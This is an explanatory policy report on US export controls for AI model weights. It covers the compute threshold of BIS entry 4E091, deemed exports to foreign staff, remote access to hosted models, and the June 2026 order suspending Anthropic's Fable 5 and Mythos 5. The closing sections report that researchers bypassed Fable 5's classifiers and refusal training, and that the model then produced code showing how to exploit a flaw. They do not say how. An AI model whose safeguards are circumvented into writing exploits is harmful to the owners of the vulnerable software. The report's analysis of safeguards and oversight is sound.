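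BIS added a new red flag for cloud companies. If the American subsidiary of an Indian company rents chips in Texas to train a model above the threshold, it could copy the finished weights to India without telling the cloud company. BIS therefore wanted the cloud company to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If the customer did, the cloud company was to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise, a cloud company that assisted with the training could be treated as having aided and abetted an illegal export.

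### The exclusion for models weaker than the best open one

The entry did not cover published weights. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best published one, because nobody would have a reason to steal a model worse than one they could download. An exporter could find out whether a model qualified by using guidance from BIS, relying on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or asking BIS to classify the model.

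BIS described this exclusion in terms of how powerful a model was, but the entry defined it by the number of operations used in training. The entry excluded a closed model if its training took fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model. Suppose that number was 3 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been exempt even if its developer's secret methods had made it better than the open one. BIS itself gave such methods as one reason why closed models were ahead.

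The number could rise as open models improved, but under the entry it "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". The best open model could come from any country, so a Chinese company could have freed some American weights from American controls by publishing a strong enough model.

### Fine-tuned, quantised and retrained weights

The entry counted the operations in a model's original training and any later training, such as fine-tuning. Its method gives the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, with two to run the model and four to work out how to change the weights. At that rate, a model with 1 trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

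Because the count included the original training, fine-tuning could never take a closed model below the threshold. A controlled model would still have been controlled after $90 of fine-tuning. The rule on foreign-made weights also mentioned quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The entry itself did not, but it would be hard to argue that quantising an American model's weights made them a different item.

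Models built on published weights had an allowance for extra training. A derived model stayed outside the entry unless the extra training exceeded the higher of two figures:

- 2.5 × 10^25 operations;
- 25% of the operations needed to match the best open model.

The two figures are equal when matching the best open model takes exactly 10^26 operations. The fixed figure applies below that level, and the percentage applies above it. (BIS's introduction to the rule gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself has 2.5 × 10^25.) The EU's one-third guideline also measures extra training as a share of compute, but the EU uses it to decide who is responsible for a modified model, while BIS used its percentage to decide whether the model was on the list.

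BIS also set a rule for models trained on data that another model had generated. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data to the model's total. If the weights of the data-generating model were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. This could bring a very small model above the threshold.

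The table shows how these rules would have applied. It assumes that matching the best open model takes 9.5 × 10^25 operations.

| Unpublished weights that a company wants to export | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|
| A fine-tuned version of a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Yes |
| An open model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, plus 1 × 10^25 of private training | No, because the extra training is within the allowance |
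| The same open model, plus 3 × 10^25 operations of private training | Yes |
| A small model that did a fifth of its training on unpublished data from a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Yes |

The entry did not mention adapters. An adapter consists of values learned in training, so an adapter for a controlled model could count as some of that model's weights. The entry set no minimum size, so on that reading a company would have needed a licence to send a 35 MB file that is useless without the base model. The company could argue that the entry covered the weights of "an artificial intelligence model", and that an adapter is not a model by itself.

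### How BIS dropped the entry

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply, according to GAO. The deadline for the security conditions for storing weights was 15 January 2026. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the American law firm Pillsbury. BIS said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime.

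4E091 stayed on the control list for another 18 months because a press release does not change a regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described that rule as rescinding parts of the 2025 framework. BIS removed the framework in its rule on data centres, which it filed on 16 November 2026 and which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions removed. BIS confirmed in the new rule that it had never enforced the framework.

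After the removal, the EAR still apply to unpublished American technology, including closed weights, so BIS can still use catch-all clauses and individual notices. The government has also developed a framework for AI models but had not published it by October 2026. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a de facto licensing system and notes that it is unclear which models it covers. Under 4E091, a developer could check whether its own model was covered.

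### Does training compute measure capability?

BIS defended its choice of training compute with evidence that, for a given architecture, models trained with more operations generally perform better. But developers keep changing their architectures, data and training methods, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. If the number of operations needed to reach a given performance fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later.

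The best evidence against the threshold came two weeks after BIS removed the entry. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of these models used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The threshold, which BIS had set for the next generation of models, would have missed several of the strongest models released less than two years later.

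backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the disclosed figures include training after the initial stage, but a reply points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Anthropic's count might also differ from BIS's. For example, a developer might train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, more than a tenth of them using unpublished data from an older closed model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. Under 4E091, the total would be at least 1.1 × 10^26, and the entry would cover the model.

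The main argument for a compute threshold is that developers know a model's training compute before they release it, and usually before they start training it. BIS pointed out that developers of advanced models set a compute budget at the outset. A company could therefore find out early whether it would need a licence. Two engineers with the same training records should also reach roughly the same figure, whereas two teams assessing whether a model could help make a nerve agent can't be expected to agree. Counting operations also doesn't require anyone to elicit dangerous instructions from the model.

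These are good reasons to use compute as a first filter for choosing which models officials should examine more closely. But a first filter has to catch nearly every model that matters, and Kaplan's figures suggest that this one would have missed too many. BIS could have lowered the threshold to 10^25, which would have covered more of the strong models but also many weaker ones. It had rejected a lower threshold in 2025 because companies already stored the models it would have added around the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones.

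Compute can be worth controlling even if it is a poor way to rank models. Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run the experiments that lead to better methods. That supports controls on chips more than a limit on the operations used to train a single set of weights. Outside export law, backslashN worries that proposed international agreements depend on monitoring large clusters, which would achieve less if developers could train dangerous models on small ones.

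### The robots' model and its adapter

Training the robots' onboard model took about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, or about 1/600 of the 10^26 threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about 24 million repetitions of the owner's fine-tuning on footage of people walking. Entry 4E091 would therefore have covered neither the model nor the adapter that teaches it to follow people.

The rule on generated data could have created an odd exception. The small onboard model would have been a listed item if a large closed model above the threshold had written the movement descriptions for a fifth of its training and the developer had kept them private. The maker would then have needed a licence to send the 200 robots to a logistics company in Brazil. A rival's robots with the same skills would have needed no licence if their model had been trained on published data.

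Training the larger model that the robots consult over a network might well have taken more than 10^26 operations. BIS imposed no new restrictions on using such a model remotely. But the maker might have wanted to host the model in Brazil so that the robots got faster answers. An American maker could have put the weights on its own secure servers there under the exception for allied companies. It would have needed a licence to put them on the logistics company's servers, and BIS would probably have refused.

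### Other ways to decide which weights to control

Officials could test what a model can do instead of counting the operations used to train it. This is closer to what governments care about, and it would not matter how little computation the training took. Entry 4E091 already relied partly on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) to identify the best open model, but it used an average of common benchmarks, which measures general ability. A model could have a low average and still be unusually good at virology.

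A specialised model could also be dangerous with very little compute. To justify the controls, BIS described how a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons. Such a model might need far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the entry would not have covered BIS's own example unless the model was also very large.

Tests also have weaknesses. The result depends on the testers' skill and the tools they give the model, and a company that wants an export licence has little reason to look hard for dangerous abilities. Government laboratories could do the testing, but developers release models every few weeks, so a licence that took three months would often arrive after the next model was released.

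Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies base common limits partly on it. Unlike compute, loss falls when training methods improve, and a developer can measure it before release. Kaplan objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. It would also be of little use for robots, because predicting text well doesn't make a model good at moving a robot arm.

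Governments could instead name the functions that worry them. In January 2020 BIS listed software specially designed to train neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, and described the features the software had to have to be covered. This approach suits single-purpose products better than general models, which may be able to analyse the same images without having been specially designed to do so.

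Listing modules by purpose would cover items that a compute threshold cannot. An entry might cover "weights specially designed to make a robot follow a person without that person's cooperation", including an adapter of only 8 MB. Officials would look at the developer's contracts, advertisements and training data, much as they do for other specially designed items. A company that trained an adapter for an army would find it hard to deny the purpose, but an adapter trained to follow warehouse workers would fall outside the entry, even though a military unit could use the same file.

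| Test | Would it cover the robots' onboard model? | Would it cover an adapter for following people? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 training operations | Normally no | Normally no |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Only if the tests include following people | Only if officials test it with the base model |
| Pretraining loss | Probably not | No |
| A list of named functions | No, because it is a general model | Yes, if the list names the function |
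| The module's purpose | No | Yes, if the developer made it for surveillance |

Controlling weapons-related models and modules by their purpose seems the most practical addition to existing law, because it would affect few ordinary developers. It would not cover an owner who trains an adapter at home and never sends it anywhere. For general models, officials could still use training compute to choose which ones to test if the threshold fell as training methods improved, but Entry 4E091 had no mechanism for lowering it.

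### The argument over open weights

The control excluded published weights. If BIS had refused to let a company send a closed model to a hospital in Brazil, the company could apparently have published the weights instead, and the hospital or any army could then have downloaded them without a licence. BIS was in effect relying on developers' wish to protect their investment to keep them from publishing.

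It accepted this because in January 2025 it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small companies use open weights to build products that large AI developers lack the expertise to make, such as many leading translation applications. Independent researchers use them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and governments can examine the models for themselves.

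The safety research in the previous section supports that last point. TamperBench tested whether 21 models kept their safeguards after being retrained, which required access to their weights. A researcher who can only send questions to a hosted model can't run that experiment. Developers could give selected laboratories access to closed weights, but they would then be choosing who tests their models. However, a researcher who finds a serious flaw in an open model cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

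A control on publication might also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights, since nobody can read ideas in a list of billions of numbers, but researchers do publish weights so that others can check and extend their work.

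Opponents of controls also argue that users would switch to foreign models. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish weights that anyone can download. If American companies could not do the same, a robot maker in Brazil would probably build on a Chinese model, and American developers would lose customers and no one would be safer. BIS accepted much of this reasoning in 2025. It expected foreign developers to keep offering increasingly powerful models, and concluded that controls on general models behind the frontier would be ineffective.

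The argument is strong for small models like the robots', which have many substitutes. For frontier models, its strength depends on how far behind the foreign models are. If the best foreign open model is six months behind an American one, a control delays foreign access to that level of capability by at most six months. BIS thought such delays would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop protections before the weights spread. Software companies, for example, could use the time to repair flaws that a new model can find. That would justify delaying publication of a few very capable models, but not a permanent ban, because the delay stops being useful once an equally capable foreign model is available.

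## Deemed exports: sharing technology with foreign nationals at home

A control on model weights normally applies when a company sends the file abroad. But a foreign engineer can copy the weights, or learn how to make a new skill module, at the developer's office in California. The US deemed-export rule covers such cases. If a company in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign national there, the law treats this as if the company had exported the technology to the foreign national's own country.

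### What counts as a release

Section 734.13 of the EAR, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, defines a deemed export as "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. A foreign person is anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Technology here means the information needed to develop, produce, operate or repair an item, such as a design drawing or a service manual.

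An employer needs a licence to share information with a foreign national only if it would need one to send the same information to that person's country, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023). For example, if a design needs a licence for export to China but not to Germany, a company in Ohio can show it to a German engineer without a licence but needs one before showing it to a Chinese engineer.

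Under § 734.15, a release can happen when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange that information in speech or writing. A conversation over lunch may therefore be a release, and so may a factory tour if the visitor can see how the machines are made.

BIS rewrote these definitions in 2016. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes BIS as saying at the time that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Being able to access technology is not a release either, because it reveals nothing. For example, an employee with a key to a filing cabinet has not yet received the drawings inside. But anyone who uses a password to obtain technology, or to give it to somebody else, needs the same permission as for an ordinary export.

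### Which nationality counts

A deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen is treated as Canadian. The earlier Code of Federal Regulations (2014) referred to the person's "home country or countries", which left it unclear how to treat someone with two passports.

The American rules on arms exports are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that a release under those rules counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship. The same engineer would count as both Iranian and Canadian.

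An employer can check a person's most recent nationality from a passport and residence papers, so the test is easy to apply. But it is a rough guide to risk because it leaves out any family, debts or former employers the person has in another country.

### Using a machine and learning how to make it

According to the University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*, a foreign student in the United States can operate a controlled machine without a licence, but the university may need one before giving the student technology or source code. When a course ends, a laser the student has operated stays in the laboratory, but a student who has learned how to build one takes that knowledge home.

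The rule excludes object code for much the same reason. Source code is the text that programmers write and read, while object code is the version that a computer executes. Someone can run a program from its object code without learning how it works. BIS excludes object code even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The exclusion applies only inside the United States, so emailing the same object code to India is still an export.

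In the 2000s, American officials tried to make the rule on machines stricter. Many control list entries cover technology for the "use" of an item, which the EAR define as information for operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Because of the word "and", teaching a student only to operate a machine does not release "use" technology. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended changing "and" to "or", and basing nationality on country of birth. When BIS asked for comments in 2005, universities objected that they would need licences for foreign students to do routine laboratory work. BIS dropped both ideas in 2006.

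### Published information and fundamental research

Published technology and software are generally outside the EAR, so nobody needs a licence to share them with a foreign colleague. Posting a file on a public website counts as publication. So does sending a manuscript to a foreign co-author or journal editor, if the author intends to make it public. Material taught in a university's catalogue courses is also exempt.

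One exception to the rule on publication resembles a control on skill modules. A file for making a firearm or its frame stays under the EAR even after someone posts it online, if it is ready to load into a computer-controlled machine tool or 3D printer. The file gives a general-purpose machine one particular task. BIS could define the file narrowly because it knew exactly what the finished product would be. A module for following people would be harder to define because it also has uses in warehouses.

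The results of fundamental research are exempt if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted restrictions on doing so. The exemption does not cover controlled material supplied for the research. Suppose a developer gives a university its closed weights, in confidence, for a safety study. The university can discuss its findings with a Brazilian student, but giving the student the weights could be a deemed export. If a company decides to keep a research result secret, that result becomes subject to the EAR. AI companies often do this, publishing some of their methods and keeping others secret.

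### Universities, chip firms and licence numbers

Organisations that use deemed-export licences include universities, research institutes, biochemical firms and computer companies. BIS has never monitored them very closely. In 2002 GAO recommended a programme to check whether licence holders followed the security conditions in their licences. According to the inspector general, GAO found in 2011 that no such programme existed, and in 2022 that BIS had not fully assessed the risk of unauthorised releases at universities. A senior BIS official said that BIS had since carried out all but one of the recommendations in the 2002 and 2022 reports, but the inspector general did not verify this claim.

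BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* reports about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in 2025, with an average processing time of 62 days. Most were presumably for ordinary exports. BIS's *Licensing Analysis* says only that the bureau decides "many" deemed-export applications. A university hiring a professor can tolerate a two-month wait, but an AI developer may release a new model in that time.

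When BIS restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China in October 2022, it left out deemed exports. An American chip company can therefore show its Chinese engineer in Texas a design that it could not email to Shanghai without a licence. BIS officials said the security benefits of foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would pass the technology on, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China’s Military-Civilian* (2024).

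The inspector general did not dispute that judgement, but objected that nothing had replaced the licences. BIS relied on companies to control access and had no programme to check whether they did. A licence application would at least have given officials a chance to assess the employee. The licensing procedure seemed sound, since the auditors checked 76 approved applications for exports to China and found none that broke the rules.

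BIS asked for public comment on the exclusion in October 2023. Most commenters supported it, warning that a licence requirement would interfere with recruitment, force companies to remove experienced staff and disrupt project planning. Companies that need foreign engineers have an interest in making this argument. BIS kept the exclusion. In August 2024 it agreed to do more to reduce the risk and planned further outreach to companies, a much weaker measure than inspecting their controls.

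### The European approach

EU law has no general equivalent of the deemed export, because Regulation 2021/821 mainly covers software and technology that leave the EU. If an Indian engineer who lives in Munich studies a German company's controlled designs at work, no export takes place. If she takes the designs to Bangalore on her laptop, or opens them from there, the company may need a licence.

The nearest European rule concerns technical assistance to residents of non-EU countries who are temporarily in the EU. It applies only if the assistance relates to listed items and the provider knows, or the authorities say, that the assistance is for one of the weapons or military uses in Article 4. A German engineer who trains a visiting missile technician could need permission. The rule depends on where the person receiving the help lives, so it would not cover a permanent employee from the technician's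 country.

The European approach is much easier on employers, but it may give a government no chance to intervene until the engineer leaves the country. If the engineer has memorised a method, customs officers will have no file to find.

### Are model weights technology?

The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, so its effect on an AI developer depends on how the law classifies model weights. The EAR's general definitions predate modern AI models, and weights do not clearly fit any of them.

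The argument for treating model weights as technology is that nobody can operate a model without them, so they are information needed to use it. BIS took this view in entry 4E091. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and according to Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release. But technology usually means knowledge about an item, such as how to build or repair it. The weights are closer to a lathe than to its manual, because a list of seven billion numbers explains nothing to someone who reads it.

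BIS was also inconsistent in 2025, when the rule that listed weights as technology described AI models as "software programs". If weights are software, they could be source code or object code.

Source code is probably the weakest of the classifications for model weights. The argument for it is that developers change a model by starting from its weights, much as programmers change a program by editing its source. But unlike source code, weights are not something people write or can read.

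Object code is a better match in some ways. Like weights, it is produced automatically, and people generally can't read it. But object code consists of instructions translated from source code, whereas weights are numbers that a separate program uses in its calculations. The reason for excluding object code also doesn't apply well to weights. Someone with only a program's object code can run it but will struggle to change it, while someone with a model's weights can give the model a new skill for less than $100.

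A company could also argue that weights are none of these things. Information that does not meet the definition of technology is outside the EAR, and the company could say that its weights are just data, like a table of rainfall measurements. The comparison is poor because a model cannot run without its weights. But if a court accepted the argument, BIS would have to change its definitions before it could control weights again.

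Suppose a laboratory in California employs an Indian engineer on a work visa, and BIS wants to require a licence before anyone in India or any Indian citizen can have the laboratory's weights. The classification would have these effects:

| If weights are | Giving her a copy in California | Sending her a copy in India |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | BIS can require a licence | BIS can require a licence |
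| Source code | BIS can require a licence | BIS can require a licence |
| Object code | Not a deemed export | BIS can require a licence |
| None of these | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

Model weights seem best classified as technology under the present definitions, mainly because BIS has already classified them that way and the alternatives are no better. The classification currently affects few people. No list entry has named model weights since BIS removed 4E091, so the laboratory can normally give them to the engineer without a licence. BIS can still impose a licence requirement by notice, as it did in June 2026 with an order that also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

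### What the engineer does with the model

If a new entry listed the weights as technology, the engineer's position would depend on her work.

Suppose a foreign national working at a laboratory has permission to open the weights file but never does. Under BIS's 2016 reasoning, this is potential access, not a release. If she opens the file and sees only numbers, the laboratory could argue that she hasn't learned anything. That argument fails once she copies the file to her own computer, because § 734.13 covers "otherwise transferring" technology as well as releasing it. A cautious laboratory would therefore block copying and log who opens the file.

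Encryption can let foreign staff maintain servers without the controlled technology on them being released. Under § 734.18, being able to access properly encrypted technology does not count as a release, so a technician could move an encrypted file between machines as long as nobody gave him the key.

If the engineer fine-tunes the model through an internal tool, she chooses examples, starts the training and sees test scores, but the original weights and the new adapter stay on the server. She can change what the model does without inspecting any weights, so the tool has probably not released them to her. This result is strange if the government is concerned about what people can make a model do, because an engineer could give the model a forbidden skill without receiving the listed item, while a colleague who copied the weights for a backup would need a licence.

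She may still learn a lot from the tool, such as which examples work best and how long to train. This know-how could itself count as technology, but entry 4E091 covered only the values a model learns in training, not the methods for producing them. A government that wanted to control the methods would have to list them separately.

If she writes a skill module as a page of instructions, the laboratory has not released the module to her, because she wrote it. Any deemed export would happen earlier, when colleagues tell her unpublished details of how the system works. For the warehouse robots, sharing those details would normally need no licence either, because no list entry covers information about following people.

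### The exemption in the January 2025 rule

BIS largely avoided these problems when it listed model weights. The licence requirement in the January 2025 rule did not apply to deemed exports to people who worked for companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allied countries and territories. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the exemption as covering "permanent regular employees".

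The Indian engineer could therefore have worked directly with the weights of her American employer's strongest model, even though BIS would probably have refused a licence to send those weights to a hospital in India.

The exemption did not cover contractors or visiting researchers, because they were not permanent employees. Nor did it cover a laboratory in California owned by an Indian company, which would have needed a licence before giving listed weights to its Indian staff. Any company may also have needed a licence to give the weights to Iranian, Syrian or North Korean citizens, because the exemption lifted only one of the entry's two licence requirements. The other, imposed for anti-terrorism reasons, applied to those three countries.

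BIS thus made the same choice for weights as it had for chips, accepting some risk of leaks so that American companies could keep hiring foreign nationals. Both choices produced little evidence of the harm that requiring deemed-export licences would have done, because companies never had to apply for them.

### Would the rule help with skill modules?

The deemed-export rule can apply to what people learn, which is an advantage over any control on files. Suppose an engineer spends three years at the robots' maker, learns its unpublished methods for training a robot to track a moving person, and then goes home without any files and writes tracking modules for an army. A control on weights or adapters would not apply to her new modules, because she makes them abroad from her own knowledge. But if the methods were on the control list, the maker would have needed a licence before teaching them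 to her.

The deemed export rule would matter most for third-party modules and retraining by owners, since both require people who know how to do the work. But much of that knowledge is public. Anyone can read how to make a low-rank adapter, download an open model and practise on it. The rule would apply only to the part that companies keep secret, and only if a government could describe that part well enough to list it.

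Deemed-export licensing would also not cover Americans, so an American engineer with the same training can learn the methods without a licence. If she later teaches them to a foreign army, she may be breaking other export rules, but no official will have reviewed her employment beforehand.

The burden would fall on companies with many foreign staff, which appear to include AI developers. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference. Of the top-tier researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures overstate how many people would need licences, because some had since become American citizens or permanent residents, and the sample included people at universities. Even so, a strict rule on Chinese nationals alone could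 affect a substantial share of the people who build these models.

Rozenshtein argues that a control on the weights of a hosted model would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees and hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights. In the short term, the control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. In the longer term, it would make foreign researchers much harder to recruit.

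Leaks by employees are a problem, however. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Prosecutors did not need the deemed-export rule to bring that case, but they could act only after Ding had taken the files. A licence requirement might have led to more checks beforehand. Licensing officials might still have approved him, since an application from someone with no criminal record and a good job offer looks much the same whether or not he later steals secrets.

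The EAR already contain a less disruptive model in § 734.20, which applies when a foreign company shares American technology with employees from other countries. One of its options lets the company do this without a separate licence for each person if it meets several conditions:

- It has permission to hold the technology itself.
- The person is a permanent and regular employee and has signed a non-disclosure agreement.
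- The company has checked the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, and has a security plan.
- It keeps the records for at least five years and shows them to BIS on request.

Under this option, nationality alone does not bar anyone from the technology, but substantive contacts with an embargoed country create a presumption of risk. A similar arrangement would suit AI developers in the United States better than individual licences, because a new employee could start work as soon as the company had finished its own checks. BIS would have to inspect those checks, and the inspector general found that it was not doing so at chip companies.

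## Remote use: is access to a hosted model an export?

Most customers of the leading AI developers never receive a model's weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and send back answers. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can change the model after the sale. It can also read the requests and cut off any customer within minutes.

A government that wants to control a hosted model therefore needs to deal with only one company. But export law applies when an item leaves the country or a foreign person receives technology, and the weights of a hosted model stay where they are. If the maker of the warehouse robots retrains its hosted model so that the robots can follow people, robots abroad gain a new use without anyone sending them a file.

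### What BIS said about cloud computing

In January 2009, in reply to a company's question, BIS said that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. It was also not the exporter of the results of a calculation if a foreign customer downloaded them.

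Even under the opinion, a provider that sent customers unpublished software or manuals for using the service could be exporting them. The separate rule on "support" still applied, so an American provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist a chemical weapons programme.

According to DeButts (2014), BIS confirmed in a second opinion, in January 2011, that a cloud provider did not make a deemed export by letting a foreign national on its staff monitor and maintain its servers and software. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), an American law firm, pointed out that the EAR did not directly discuss cloud computing, so companies had little to rely on besides these opinions.

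The third opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the case closest to a hosted model. A company asked BIS about an online store whose customers used programs on the store's servers instead of downloading them. BIS replied that a foreign user who sends data to an American server and gets processed data back has not received any software. It said that certain foreign governments could use encryption programs on a server in the United States without a licence, even though the company would have needed one to send them the programs. BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context", but did not explain when.

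The 2014 opinion describes a chatbot quite well if "model" replaces "program". But an advisory opinion answers one company's questions about one set of facts, and BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts could lead to different obligations. The provider in 2009 could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI developer supplies the model and can read the requests. Even so, the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that all three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026 and that companies widely relied on them.

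### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would change this by authorising BIS to regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026). According to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the bill covers only access that comes from outside the item's physical location and poses a serious national security risk.

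The bill's supporters are mainly concerned with AI chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) calls the current situation a dangerous loophole, because foreign adversaries can rent computing power from chips they are not allowed to buy. But the bill is not limited to chips, so it could also cover a hosted model.

The last action recorded in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* is from 13 January, when the Senate received the bill and referred it to its banking committee. BIS's November 2026 rule on foreign data centres has since dealt with part of the problem without the bill. The rule controls what happens to American chips abroad, so it does not settle whether using a model in an American data centre is an export.

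### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

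The two products therefore differed mostly in the safeguards around the model. Some safeguards came from refusal training, and others were classifiers, smaller AI systems that act as filters. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers may then reach only harmless content.

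Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to bypass some of these safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. The government learned of the researchers' report.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". According to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

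The letter cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries.

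Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a Canadian working in Seattle, for example. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

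### How the order ended

Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

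On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The Commerce Department had assessed the "diversion risks" and Lutnick had decided that the safeguards were appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

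So the product with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government was relying on the users in one case and the safeguards in the other. Officials could vet a list of organisations that defend critical infrastructure but not hundreds of millions of people, so for Fable 5 they had to decide whether the classifiers were good enough.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Spencer Fane reports that Lutnick's letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for its releases, and to report malicious activity. The letter also reserves the right to reimpose the licence requirement if "circumstances change" or Anthropic breaks its commitments. It sets no criteria for doing so and does not promise Anthropic notice or a hearing.

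### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic and the government gave very different accounts. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to bypasses, and that recalling a model over one bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company the same way.

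Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Rozenshtein recounts the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious bypass that gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", and the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Anthropic refused and that the administration reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort.

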